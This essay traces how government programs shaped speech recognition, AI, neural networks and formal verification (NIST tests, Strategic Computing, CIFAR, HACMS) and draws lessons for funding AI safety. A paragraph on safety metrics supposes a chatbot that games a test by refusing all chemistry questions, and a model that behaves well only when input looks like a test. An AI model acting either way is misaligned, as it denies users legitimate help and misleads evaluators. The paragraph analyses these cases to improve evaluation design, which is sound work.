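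A round starts with a task, such as transcribing news broadcasts, and a shared set of recordings with correct transcripts that every team can use to build its system. The organisers publish a scoring plan in advance. They withhold a second set of recordings until the test begins, then release it without transcripts. Each team runs its system on these recordings and sends the output to NIST, which scores every entry in the same way. Afterwards the teams meet, and each explains how it got its score. *Authors vs. Speakers*, a blog post by Liberman, a linguist who has written much of the method's history, describes the withheld data and the advance scoring plan.

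These arrangements remove most of what people argued about in 1976. Systems that transcribe the same recordings face the same difficulty, and nobody can tune a system to sentences they have not heard. At the meeting, the losing teams also learn what the winner did. Later, the chip managers whom Fuchs studied used workshops in much the same way, but speech researchers had a stronger reason to listen, because they could see from the scores whose methods were worth copying.

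The usual score is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022) gives an example of word error rate. Someone says the nine words "wake me up at eight twenty five a m", and the system produces "wake me pat eight thirty five a m". It replaced "up" with "pat", dropped "at" and replaced "twenty" with "thirty", so the rate is 3/9, or 33.3%. A perfect transcript scores zero, and a system that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

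Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, reported a lowest word error rate of 13.5% on English-language news, down from 16.2% the year before. Easier recordings could explain some of this drop of about a sixth. A separate contest in 1998 limited processing time to less than ten times the length of the recording, and its best entry had an error rate of 16.1%, roughly matching the previous year's best.

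By Liberman's account, speech researchers disliked the arrangement at first and compared it to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and tested over and over. Later, the same people were testing their own systems every hour, because automatic scoring let them quickly see whether a change had helped. In a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS 2011), he wrote that the tests began as protection against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to communicate.

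The shared tests also drew in researchers whom DARPA was not paying. The National Research Council lists AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI among groups that took part alongside the government's contractors. This is the clearest case so far of researchers following a program without its money, and their participation cost DARPA little beyond the recordings and the scoring. But these groups already worked on speech. The tests changed which speech problems they worked on and how they compared results, a smaller change than bringing them in from another subject.

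### From linguistic rules to statistics

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, speech researchers largely gave up hand-written linguistic rules in favour of statistics. The central idea is a choice between probabilities. Let y be the recorded sound and x a possible string of words. The system should pick the x that is most probable given y, and by Bayes's rule

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

Since p(y) is the same for every candidate, the system only has to find the x that makes p(y | x) p(x) largest. Here p(y | x) measures how well the words fit the sound, and p(x) measures how likely anyone is to say them. Nilsson notes how alike "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound. Suppose the recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well, but people say "recognize speech" fifty times as often. The system should then prefer "recognize speech" by 25 to 1. Woods's spectrogram readers had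 needed their sense of the language to make up for unclear sounds, and the system makes up for them with p(x), which is based on counts of which words follow which.

Researchers used hidden Markov models to make the calculation manageable. These models assume that each item in a sequence depends only on the one before it. The items are "hidden" because the system receives only the sound and has to infer the words and speech sounds behind it. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from recordings instead of writing rules.

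None of this began with the shared tests. The National Research Council credits the theory to L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who published it in 1967, and Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces it to government work on cryptography. James Baker applied it to speech recognition as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, in a system called Dragon. He and his wife, Janet Baker, had become interested in the problem at Rockefeller University, but moved because it had neither experts in speech understanding nor enough computing power. DARPA's program was paying for both at Carnegie Mellon. Its managers had not asked for Dragon, which was far from mainstream thinking at Carnegie Mellon and was not among the systems in the final tests.

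The Bakers went to IBM in 1975, where Frederick Jelinek's group was also pursuing statistical methods. Erman and colleagues say IBM's aim differed from DARPA's because IBM relied much less on a narrow subject and grammar to limit what a speaker could say. IBM continued its research through the years when DARPA had withdrawn. IBM's Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer published a paper on the statistical approach in 1983, according to KubeDojo's web history *The DARPA SUR Program*. DARPA resumed large-scale funding a year later.

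The tests therefore helped spread statistical methods but did not produce them. The National Research Council says that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached products. The design of the tests probably favoured statistics, because a large common set of transcribed recordings helps a team that estimates probabilities from data more than one that writes rules, and automatic scoring does not reward a linguistically interesting explanation. But IBM already had the method, the staff and a commercial reason to continue, and faster computers would have helped the statistical approach even without the tests. The rest of the field would probably have followed IBM more slowly.

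The commercial record is similarly mixed. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was slow to turn research into products. They worked for a subsidiary of Exxon, then founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released a competitor the next month. The two programs together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. DARPA had paid for the laboratory where Baker built the original system and later for some of the company's research, but private employers supported the Bakers for most of the decade in between. Nobody at the agency could have known in 1971 which of its projects would matter, and the National Research Council cites the episode as a reason to fund competing approaches, even those outside the mainstream.

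### What a score leaves out

In KDnuggets's example, the system made three errors, which word error rate counts equally. Writing "pat" for "up" is harmless, since anyone can guess what the speaker meant, but writing "thirty" for "twenty" sets the alarm ten minutes late. The 1976 program's measure was closer to what users care about, because it counted a sentence as correct if it led to the right database query. By Erman and colleagues' figures from the end of that year, Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19% of sentences but misinterpreted only 9%. Word error rate is easier to apply to any recording, but it doesn't distinguish errors that change the meaning from those that don't.

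The choice of score can change how advanced the field appears. KDnuggets also reports a measure that scores the written form, including punctuation and how numbers are written. By this measure, the same alarm request has seven units, three of them wrong, for an error rate of 42.9%. Systems that had matched people on word error rate fell behind them again on this measure, using the same recordings. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, write that even some systems with impressive test results struggle in other uses.

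Critics also worry that shared tests discourage some kinds of research. The National Research Council thought the tests might have narrowed the range of approaches, and reported that some people saw them as a sign that DARPA was losing interest in basic research. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, complains that papers report better and better numbers with less and less insight, and calls the literature "a giant leaderboard". Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that chasing the top score crowds out interdisciplinary work and the mixture of cooperation and competition that Liberman values in the original tests. A leaderboard scores systems without requiring researchers to meet and explain their methods to rivals.

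Voorhees, who worked on similar tests for document search at NIST, replies in *On Evaluating Language Technologies* that a test is a deliberate abstraction, covering a task that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for what users want. Leaving things out removes sources of variation, so researchers can detect smaller differences between systems at lower cost. This is a good defence of using a test to compare methods, but a weaker defence of using it to decide whether a product is ready.

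Organisers can also replace a test before the field adapts too closely to it. NIST's 2008 list of its benchmark tests shows that the broadcast news test ran only from 1996 to 1999, while tests of speaker recognition, machine translation and finding spoken terms started or continued after it. Replacing tests doesn't help a researcher whose idea would take five years to produce a competitive score. But Church, the most persistent critic of shared tests, also co-wrote the argument that nobody would have funded the field without them, and in the 1980s the alternative to a narrow program was probably hardly any program.

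### What a safety program would need

To copy this method for AI safety, a program manager would need an agreed measure that improves only when safety does. Word error rate comes close for transcription. If the recordings are new and the transcripts hidden, the only way to lower the score is to transcribe more words correctly, which is what the sponsor wants.

Safety scores are much easier to raise without real improvement than speech recognition scores are. Suppose a test counts how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, and a developer cuts the count from 20 in 100 requests to zero by making the chatbot refuse every question about chemistry. The chatbot would be useless to chemists despite its perfect score, so the test also needs to count how often it refuses harmless requests. A model might also behave well only when its input looks like a test, which is not a problem with speech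 recognisers. And if scores rise whenever companies train larger models, a program could report steady progress on safety without having changed anyone's research.

A program on adversarial robustness can count successful attacks, but attackers adapt to defences, while the news recordings used to test speech recognition do not. A fixed set of hidden attacks would soon measure only protection against old attacks, so the organisers would have to pay skilled people to invent new ones for each round. Interpretability usually has no equivalent of a correct transcript, because nobody knows in advance how a network works internally. Testers can plant a known flaw and ask teams to find it, as the organisers of the later TrojAI program did with hidden backdoors, but a method that finds planted flaws may miss the ones that arise in ordinary training. In formal verification, the number of proofs is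 a poor score because a team can raise it by choosing specifications that are easy to prove and rule out little harm.

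## Strategic Computing and the rise of neural networks

DARPA's return to speech recognition in 1984 was part of Strategic Computing, a program that ran from 1983 to 1993 and aimed to create machine intelligence. The program funded new chips, new computer designs, AI software and military applications at the same time, on a schedule meant to have each ready in time for the next. It cost just over $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the fullest history of the program. In 1988 the program received $132 million, about 15% of the roughly $880 million in DARPA's *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget Justification of Estimates* (1988).

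Today's frontier models grew out of a different line of research, neural networks. DARPA put much less money into it, and a small Canadian institute helped support it when few others would. This contrast is weaker evidence than it first seems for favouring small, patient grants over large directed programs.

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, withdrew its support before they had finished, and never gave them all the records it had promised. They checked their interviews against documents that former staff had kept in garages and attics. Their account is critical but does not read as a grudge, and they give the program considerable credit.

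### Selling machine intelligence

Robert Kahn, who had worked on the Internet's protocols as a program manager, became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979. He believed that the budget cuts of the 1970s had left talented university computer scientists short of money, and that microelectronics, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He made this case to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI.

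Cooper thought that Japan mainly wanted machine translation and that its technical approach posed no great threat to the United States. But the Japanese project frightened Congress, and Cooper used it to ask for new money. The project therefore explains the size and timing of Strategic Computing better than it explains the choice of subjects, which was Kahn's.

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about what to promise. Kahn's first draft, in September 1982, asked for roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years and left most military applications for later. He said that asking for applications in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark what they would find. Cooper wanted named applications, dates and measures of progress. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper's willingness to name applications was a large part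 of why he, and not Kahn, sold the program in Washington.

The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the program would cost about $600 million over its first five years, with annual spending rising from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986. It depicted the program as a stack of layers, with shared networks, research machines and chip-making services at the bottom. The next layers up were faster chips, then computers that used many processors at once, then AI software for vision, speech, language and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Three military applications were near the top, and their requirements were supposed to "pull" the development of the layers below.

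Strategic Computing planned one application for each service. The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving truck. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems to help a pilot plan missions, judge threats and watch for faults in the aircraft. The Navy would get a battle management system to help commanders track their forces and plan operations.

### The truck that had to drive first

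DARPA estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need a computer that ran 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as fast as what was available in 1983, and was small enough to fit in the vehicle. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, asked vision researchers what schedule they considered reasonable. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". After they objected, he settled on something easier, which they still thought was too hard.

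Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. Later that year DARPA added an extra demonstration for May 1985. Several of the laboratories due to supply the advanced vision software did not yet have contracts, and MIT's did not come until August 1985, so Martin bought most of its components off the shelf. In May the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace, and steered by sight for 870 of them. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle before it, but the result depended on almost none of the research that the vehicle was meant to stimulate.

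Driving by sight was much harder than Kelly or Martin had expected. The system mistook dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the road for the road's edge. In autumn the low sun glittered off pebbles in the tarmac and confused it. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, a second handled hills but failed on curves, and a third handled curves but ran too slowly for the vehicle's computers. With a demonstration or review due every few months, Martin had reason to write software for the next test course and little time to try anything risky. One contractor's method for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not even test it in a car park.

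University researchers were supposed to use the vehicle for experiments but seldom got the chance. Carnegie Mellon's team asked for money to build its own, and by early 1986 it was testing Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with room on board for graduate students.

In November 1987 Martin's vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic bins. A review panel visited the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven", because the company was looking for existing techniques instead of combining new ones. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army, the intended customer, had shown little interest.

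The Navy's system did better, apparently because of the customer as much as the technology. Developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and changed the software as officers tried it. The Navy ended up using two expert systems for planning and analysis. The Pilot's Associate did worse, although one of its two teams performed very well in a demonstration in March 1988. DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. The result was officially a success in 1992, but no such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

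### Why the parts did not fit together

The whole plan shared the land vehicle's difficulty with timing. Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with the Apollo program, whose engineers also had to fit a vast number of parts together on a deadline. Apollo's parts already existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing needed parts that nobody had invented. Until those parts existed, nobody could say how to design the parts that would connect to them. Roland and Shiman conclude that no rational plan could have connected them in advance.

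Expert systems fell furthest short of their goals. Kahn had wanted a general-purpose program that could take in the knowledge of any field, so that developers would not have to build each new application from scratch. DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Separate techniques worked, such as methods for reasoning with uncertain facts, but the companies could not combine them into a system that suited every use. Faster computers did not solve this problem, although many researchers had hoped they would. Custom-built expert systems continued to succeed at narrow jobs.

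Staff turnover made it harder to recover. Only four of the people who planned the program in 1983 were still at DARPA in 1985. Kahn and Cooper had left, as had Ronald Ohlander, the manager for AI, who had been drafting a plan to make one contractor in each field responsible for assembling everyone else's work. His successors adopted the plan in principle but did not follow it consistently. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program in ten years. Short terms suit an agency where each program belongs to one manager, but this plan required consistent choices over a decade, and most people stayed for only two or three years.

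The new managers also had different priorities. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in late 1987, believed that DARPA should wait for a promising wave, like a surfer, rather than pick a destination and fight the current, like a swimmer. He thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed, and compared pursuing machine intelligence to rowing to the moon. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz may well have been right that expert systems were the weakest part of the program, but the planned applications depended on them, so cutting their funding meant giving up the plan.

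Stephen Squires, who managed the work on computer architecture, was meanwhile aiming for a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. From about 1990 his goal fitted better with a new government-wide effort in high-performance computing for large scientific calculations. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing to Congress, and the program ended on 30 June 1993 without any public accounting of what the billion dollars had bought.

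### What survived

Squires's own field did best. In the early 1980s most computers had a single processor, and many specialists doubted that machines with hundreds or thousands would ever be practical. Squires funded several competing designs, gave more money to those that worked at a larger scale, and supplied researchers with finished machines. The best known, the Connection Machine, had about 65,000 very simple processors and was built by a start-up called Thinking Machines. In March 1991 the company claimed a speed record of 5.2 billion arithmetic operations a second. Two months later an Intel machine, also developed with DARPA's money, reached 8.6 billion.

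Judged by the four tests, this is a reasonable case of steering. The performers did the work, it outlasted the program, and Thinking Machines and Intel gained about two-thirds of the commercial market for such computers. DARPA had partly created that market, though. In 1993 congressional auditors reported that the agency had not been involved in any major purchase of rivals' machines, and had overemphasised hardware when the software was still too primitive to make much use of it. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Single processors were also approaching physical limits, so companies would have had to turn to parallel designs eventually.

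Speech recognition met or exceeded the plan's goals. A logistics program called DART was, by some accounts, useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science by the autumn of 1988. Most of these benefits would have been possible without a master plan, and Roland and Shiman ultimately describe Strategic Computing as a pool of money that supported the field.

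Strategic Computing also missed developments in networking. Barry Leiner, who managed networking, kept his work out of the program to avoid the publicity and politics. By the time networking joined the program late in the decade, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in developing the Internet.

### Who paid for neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds up the results and applies a simple function f, so its output is

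f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. As in statistical speech recognition, nobody writes the rules by hand, but training takes many examples and a lot of arithmetic.

In the summer of 1987, a conference on neural networks in San Diego drew about 2,000 people, while researchers were losing confidence in the rest of AI. Jasper Lupo, of a DARPA office separate from the one running Strategic Computing, invited position papers on the subject and received almost 300. He then sponsored a national review, published in 1989 as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study*. Its panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and what else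 could do the same job. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who directed the study, complained that hype made it difficult for DARPA to get involved. By the end, Lupo was convinced that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing.

The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988 DARPA announced only $33 million over 17 months, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988), and would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* called this a "seed grant" program. It provided about $23 million a year, nearly half the annual rate the study had suggested, but gave researchers little reason to plan a career around the subject. Roland and Shiman say that enthusiasm for such brain-inspired designs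 had faded before Strategic Computing ended.

DARPA continued to fund some work that used neural networks. With money from a later DARPA program, Carnegie Mellon built the second Navlab, which used neural networks and drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway. Roland and Shiman remark that Strategic Computing had discounted the technology. In the mid-2000s, DARPA's Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) program paid a team that included Yann LeCun of New York University to train networks that judged from a robot's camera images which ground it could cross.

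The agency made its next large commitment in April 2009, when it called for "deeply layered" learning machines, as The Register reported in *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009). The resulting program, Deep Learning, began in 2010. LeCun and his colleague Rob Fergus received $2 million for four years, according to Wired (2010). DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) lists Stanford, Montréal and Berkeley among the other universities it supported. The program aimed to train networks on unlabelled data, so that the military could sort images and text without first paying people to describe thousands of examples. One resulting method, which analysed both photographs and sentences, won an award at a leading machine-learning conference in 2011.

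DARPA credits the program with many of the techniques behind the current rise of AI. It did support this work before most of industry, and the people it chose became leaders of the field. But LeCun had been working on neural networks since the 1980s. The program expanded a line of research that its researchers had already chosen, much as DARPA's chip managers did in Fuchs's study.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities and disciplines, had by then supported the same direction for five years. Its first program, launched in 1983, was Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, according to CIFAR's *40 years*. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a program called Neural Computation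 and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024), which Hinton led until 2014.

*How artificial intelligence revolution* (2016), a news feature, reports that CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years. It overstates CIFAR's role by calling the institute "pretty much the only organization" backing neural networks at the time, since DARPA's robot program was funding some of the same research. DARPA's 17-month trial in the late 1980s cost more than three times what CIFAR spent in a decade, before adjusting for inflation or exchange rates. LeCun and Fergus alone received about $500,000 a year from DARPA, half of CIFAR's average annual spending on its whole group.

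### Patience, processors and hindsight

CIFAR may have succeeded because how long its support lasted mattered more than how large it was. A million dollars a year cannot pay for many laboratories, but it can pay for people who already have university posts to meet, exchange ideas and feel less alone in an unpopular subject. CIFAR describes its own contribution as "connective tissue". The institute renewed the program in 2008 and 2014, so its members could reasonably expect the support to last. DARPA's trial offered far more money but would have ended before a new doctoral student finished.

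If this is right, CIFAR helped a few scientists stay with a subject they had already chosen. This differs from steering in the usual sense, which means persuading scientists to change subject, and it is probably much cheaper. A program manager who believes that a line of safety research is promising but unfashionable could do the same, though an agency that has to show progress against milestones might find this hard to defend.

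The rival explanation is that neural networks could not succeed until there was enough data and computing power, whoever was paying. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. They had trained it for five or six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two video-game graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry, and the result persuaded much of the field and the technology companies to switch to neural networks.

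Such a collection of photographs would have been hard to assemble before the web, and the computers of 1991 were too slow for the calculations. Each card could perform about 1.5 trillion operations a second at its peak, more than Squires's goal for an entire supercomputer. The Intel machine that held the speed record in 1991 would have needed about six years to do what the two cards could do in six days. No grant in 1991, however long it ran, could have produced the 2012 result. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern similarly argues that many of Strategic Computing's own goals were premature.

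Companies had developed the graphics cards for video games, so neither DARPA's neural network programs nor CIFAR can take credit for them. The network that won the contest also learned from labelled examples, whereas DARPA's Deep Learning program had bet on unlabelled data. That bet looks better now that language models learn mostly from ordinary text.

Hardware seems to be the stronger explanation for when neural networks succeeded, but it explains less about who succeeded with them, since anyone could buy the graphics cards and every team in the contest had the photographs. The group that won by a wide margin had spent years learning how to train large networks, and its leader ran CIFAR's program. Without CIFAR, another laboratory would probably have succeeded, perhaps a few years later, because DARPA and others were by then paying for similar work. Patient funding may have affected which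 researchers were ready and brought the success slightly forward.

Even this modest credit depends on choosing CIFAR in hindsight. Neural computation was one of 14 research programs at the institute, according to Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain*, and Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls it CIFAR's "most notable success". CIFAR funds its programs for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, so the other programs generally had patient support too. A fair test of the method would include their results. ARPA's computing office also funded its favoured AI laboratories steadily for years, and their work led to, among other things, the expert systems that fell short in Strategic Computing.

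Critics of large programs make the same kind of selection. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, compares the huge sums that Strategic Computing spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison omits the many others who had as little support in those years and produced nothing like the web.

Even if each of CIFAR's 14 programs had cost $10 million and the 13 without Hinton had produced nothing, the total would have been $140 million, about a seventh of the cost of Strategic Computing. But this calculation leaves out institutes that funded just as many programs without having Hinton in any of them.

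## Formal verification, from security standards to HACMS

US defence and intelligence agencies began paying researchers to prove programs correct in the early 1970s, and DARPA still does. The agencies also tried two ways of persuading companies to adopt the practice. In the 1980s they published a security standard whose top grade required formal methods. In 2012 DARPA began paying for verified software on real vehicles, and hired people to attack it. Neither effort persuaded many companies. Formal verification has spread quickly since about 2025, once AI models could write much of the proof.

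### The Orange Book and its few customers

ARPA had helped create the security problem by promoting time-sharing. When people with different clearances share a computer, its operating system has to stop each of them from reading files they aren't cleared to see. In the early 1970s, teams that tested military systems regularly found ways in, and fixing the flaws they found didn't show that there were no others. Researchers working for the Air Force proposed putting all security decisions into one small part of the operating system, a security kernel, and proving that it enforced a precise rule.

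David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, supplied the best-known rule. A program may not read information classified above its own level or write to a file classified below it. The ban on writing stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into an unclassified file.

ARPA and the National Security Agency (NSA) funded kernels of this kind and software that helped people write the proofs. Progress was slow. A UCLA team built a secure version of the Unix operating system with ARPA's money but proved only part of its code correct.

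In 1983 the Pentagon's computer security centre, which the NSA ran, published criteria for grading commercial systems. The Defense Department reissued them in 1985 as a standard known as the Orange Book. Grades ran from D up to A1. For an A1, a company had to supply a mathematical model of its security policy, a formal specification of the system's overall design, and a proof or rigorous argument that the design obeyed the model. Even this top grade did not require verified code, because the company only had to argue informally that the code matched the design.

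The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the history of this effort in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). The agencies hoped that companies would build highly secure systems for the military and then sell them to everyone else, but the market stayed tiny. Honeywell's SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in the mid-1980s, and only a handful of products followed. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on an A1 kernel for its VAX computers and cancelled it in 1990, before selling a single copy. Proof and government evaluation took so long that a graded system lagged behind its rivals in features. Export controls limited foreign sales, and the Pentagon's own buyers often chose cheaper systems with lower grades.

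Many computer scientists doubted that proving programs correct was worth the trouble. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, discuss it and reuse it, and that nobody would do this for thousands of dull pages of proof about a program. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) recalls that people long considered verification useful only in niche cases, and at worst a complete waste of time.

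The government tried to use the Orange Book to change what industry built without first making proofs easy to produce, and it mostly failed. The research funding had a more lasting effect, since ACL2 and PVS, two proof tools that researchers still use, descend from tools of that period.

### A quadcopter and a helicopter

Kathleen Fisher, a specialist in programming languages, started DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Her examples of why it was needed included a 2011 attack in which researchers took over a car's software by getting someone to play a specially altered song on its CD player.

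Proof had become more practical since the Orange Book because computers were faster and programs that search for proofs were much better. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that, on one set of problems, the best such program of 2011 solved as many in 40 seconds as the best of 2002 solved in about 1,000 seconds on the same machine.

Two pieces of verified software also existed already. NICTA, an Australian research centre, had developed seL4, the core of an operating system, and the French institute INRIA had developed CompCert, a compiler. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and CompCert comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Fisher and colleagues call the two "crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the HACMS program". Like the chip managers Fuchs studied, Fisher was expanding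 a line of research that others had started.

HACMS paid some teams to rebuild vehicles' software and another, the Red Team, to break into it. The Red Team got the source code and design documents but had no physical access to the vehicle, because DARPA was most worried about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once. Researchers developed their methods on an open-source vehicle, and engineers with access to a restricted vehicle then applied the methods to it. For aircraft, the open-source vehicle was a small quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots.

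The Red Team spent its first six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The defenders then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. Galois, a company in Oregon, created a programming language called Ivory that rules out the common memory errors. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to it. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in a widely used encryption library in 2014, came from a single missing check on memory bounds and let attackers read secret keys. The team proved that the quadcopter's software was memory-safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it.

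After 16 months the new quadcopter had most of its old abilities, including about 80% of its navigation between GPS points. The Red Team spent six weeks on it and could not break in by radio.

The next trial kept some unverified software, which was more realistic because no aircraft maker can afford to replace all its software. The engineers used seL4 to divide the main computer into two partitions. One held the verified code for communication and control. The other ran unverified Linux and a program that processed camera images. This time DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if they had already broken in. The attackers destroyed the camera program in flight, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software, and those flight tests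 took place 18 months earlier than planned.

In its last phase, HACMS added a geofence, a verified check that keeps an aircraft inside a set area even if other software fails or is compromised. In demonstrations, malicious software could not send the helicopter outside that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

### What the attackers still found

Fisher and colleagues write that the significance of the partition tests "is hard to overstate", but they worked for DARPA or had run the program. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more restrained. It credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" and describes the vulnerabilities that remained at the end.

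Some weaknesses came from specifications that did not express what people wanted. One aircraft violated its geofence. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the program early on. Engineers who were not experts in the tools also misunderstood what the tools had proved and believed their systems were safer than they were.

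These findings don't contradict the proofs, but they show how much depends on a person choosing the right statement to prove and on how that person understands the physical world. A program manager in AI safety could copy the method HACMS used to discover this, in which attackers devised new attacks in every phase and told the defenders what they had found. Vehicles are harder to compare this way than speech recognisers are by their error rates, because whether attackers can break in within six weeks depends on who they are.

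### What the seL4 proof covers

A proof of this kind compares a specification S, which describes what a system may do, with an implementation I, the actual code. In Draper Laboratory's definition, I refines S when every possible behaviour of I is also a behaviour of S. If S never allows one program to read another's memory without permission, code that refines S never allows it either.

The seL4 kernel manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages between them. Its builders proved that its C code behaves only as a specification of all those functions allows, a much stronger result than showing that it does not crash. They also proved that the kernel enforces access rules and can keep partitions from influencing each other. Because they proved that the compiled program has the same meaning as the C code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

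All this took a lot of work. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and the proof took about 480,000. The builders estimated that design and programming took two person-years, the proof took 11, and the tools and methods behind it took nine more. The kernel was only slightly slower than an unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206.

The original proof holds only if the processor works as documented and the start-up code, some hand-written machine code and the cache handling are correct. It did not rule out a program learning secrets by timing how long operations took. It also covered one version of the kernel on one type of processor, so changing either requires more proof work. In its last phase, HACMS added real-time extensions to the quadcopter's copy of seL4. According to Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, the main configuration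 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks had no complete correctness proof until June 2026, and then only for RISC-V processors.

CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, shows how much a proof depends on its assumptions. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs he had found in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, in a part without a proof and in the hardware model that its proof assumed. He found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time, though every other compiler he tested had errors in the corresponding part.

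### Who used the tools

Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military buyers would require proofs and contractors would learn to supply them, then use the same skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. The Orange Book's sponsors had hoped for something similar. HACMS at least had working vehicles to show, and Fisher reports that the program led to a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act. The clause required the Pentagon to study such methods but did not require anyone to buy them.

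DARPA says the tools have moved into parts of the US government and into defence and commercial industries. But Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reports that eight years after HACMS ended, some of DARPA's tools had reached official military programs, but "adoption has been limited". Fisher, by then the head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, was holding demonstrations to interest Pentagon buyers in existing tools. She blamed "learned helplessness", a belief among officials that software will always have holes and that they can only repair them after an attack.

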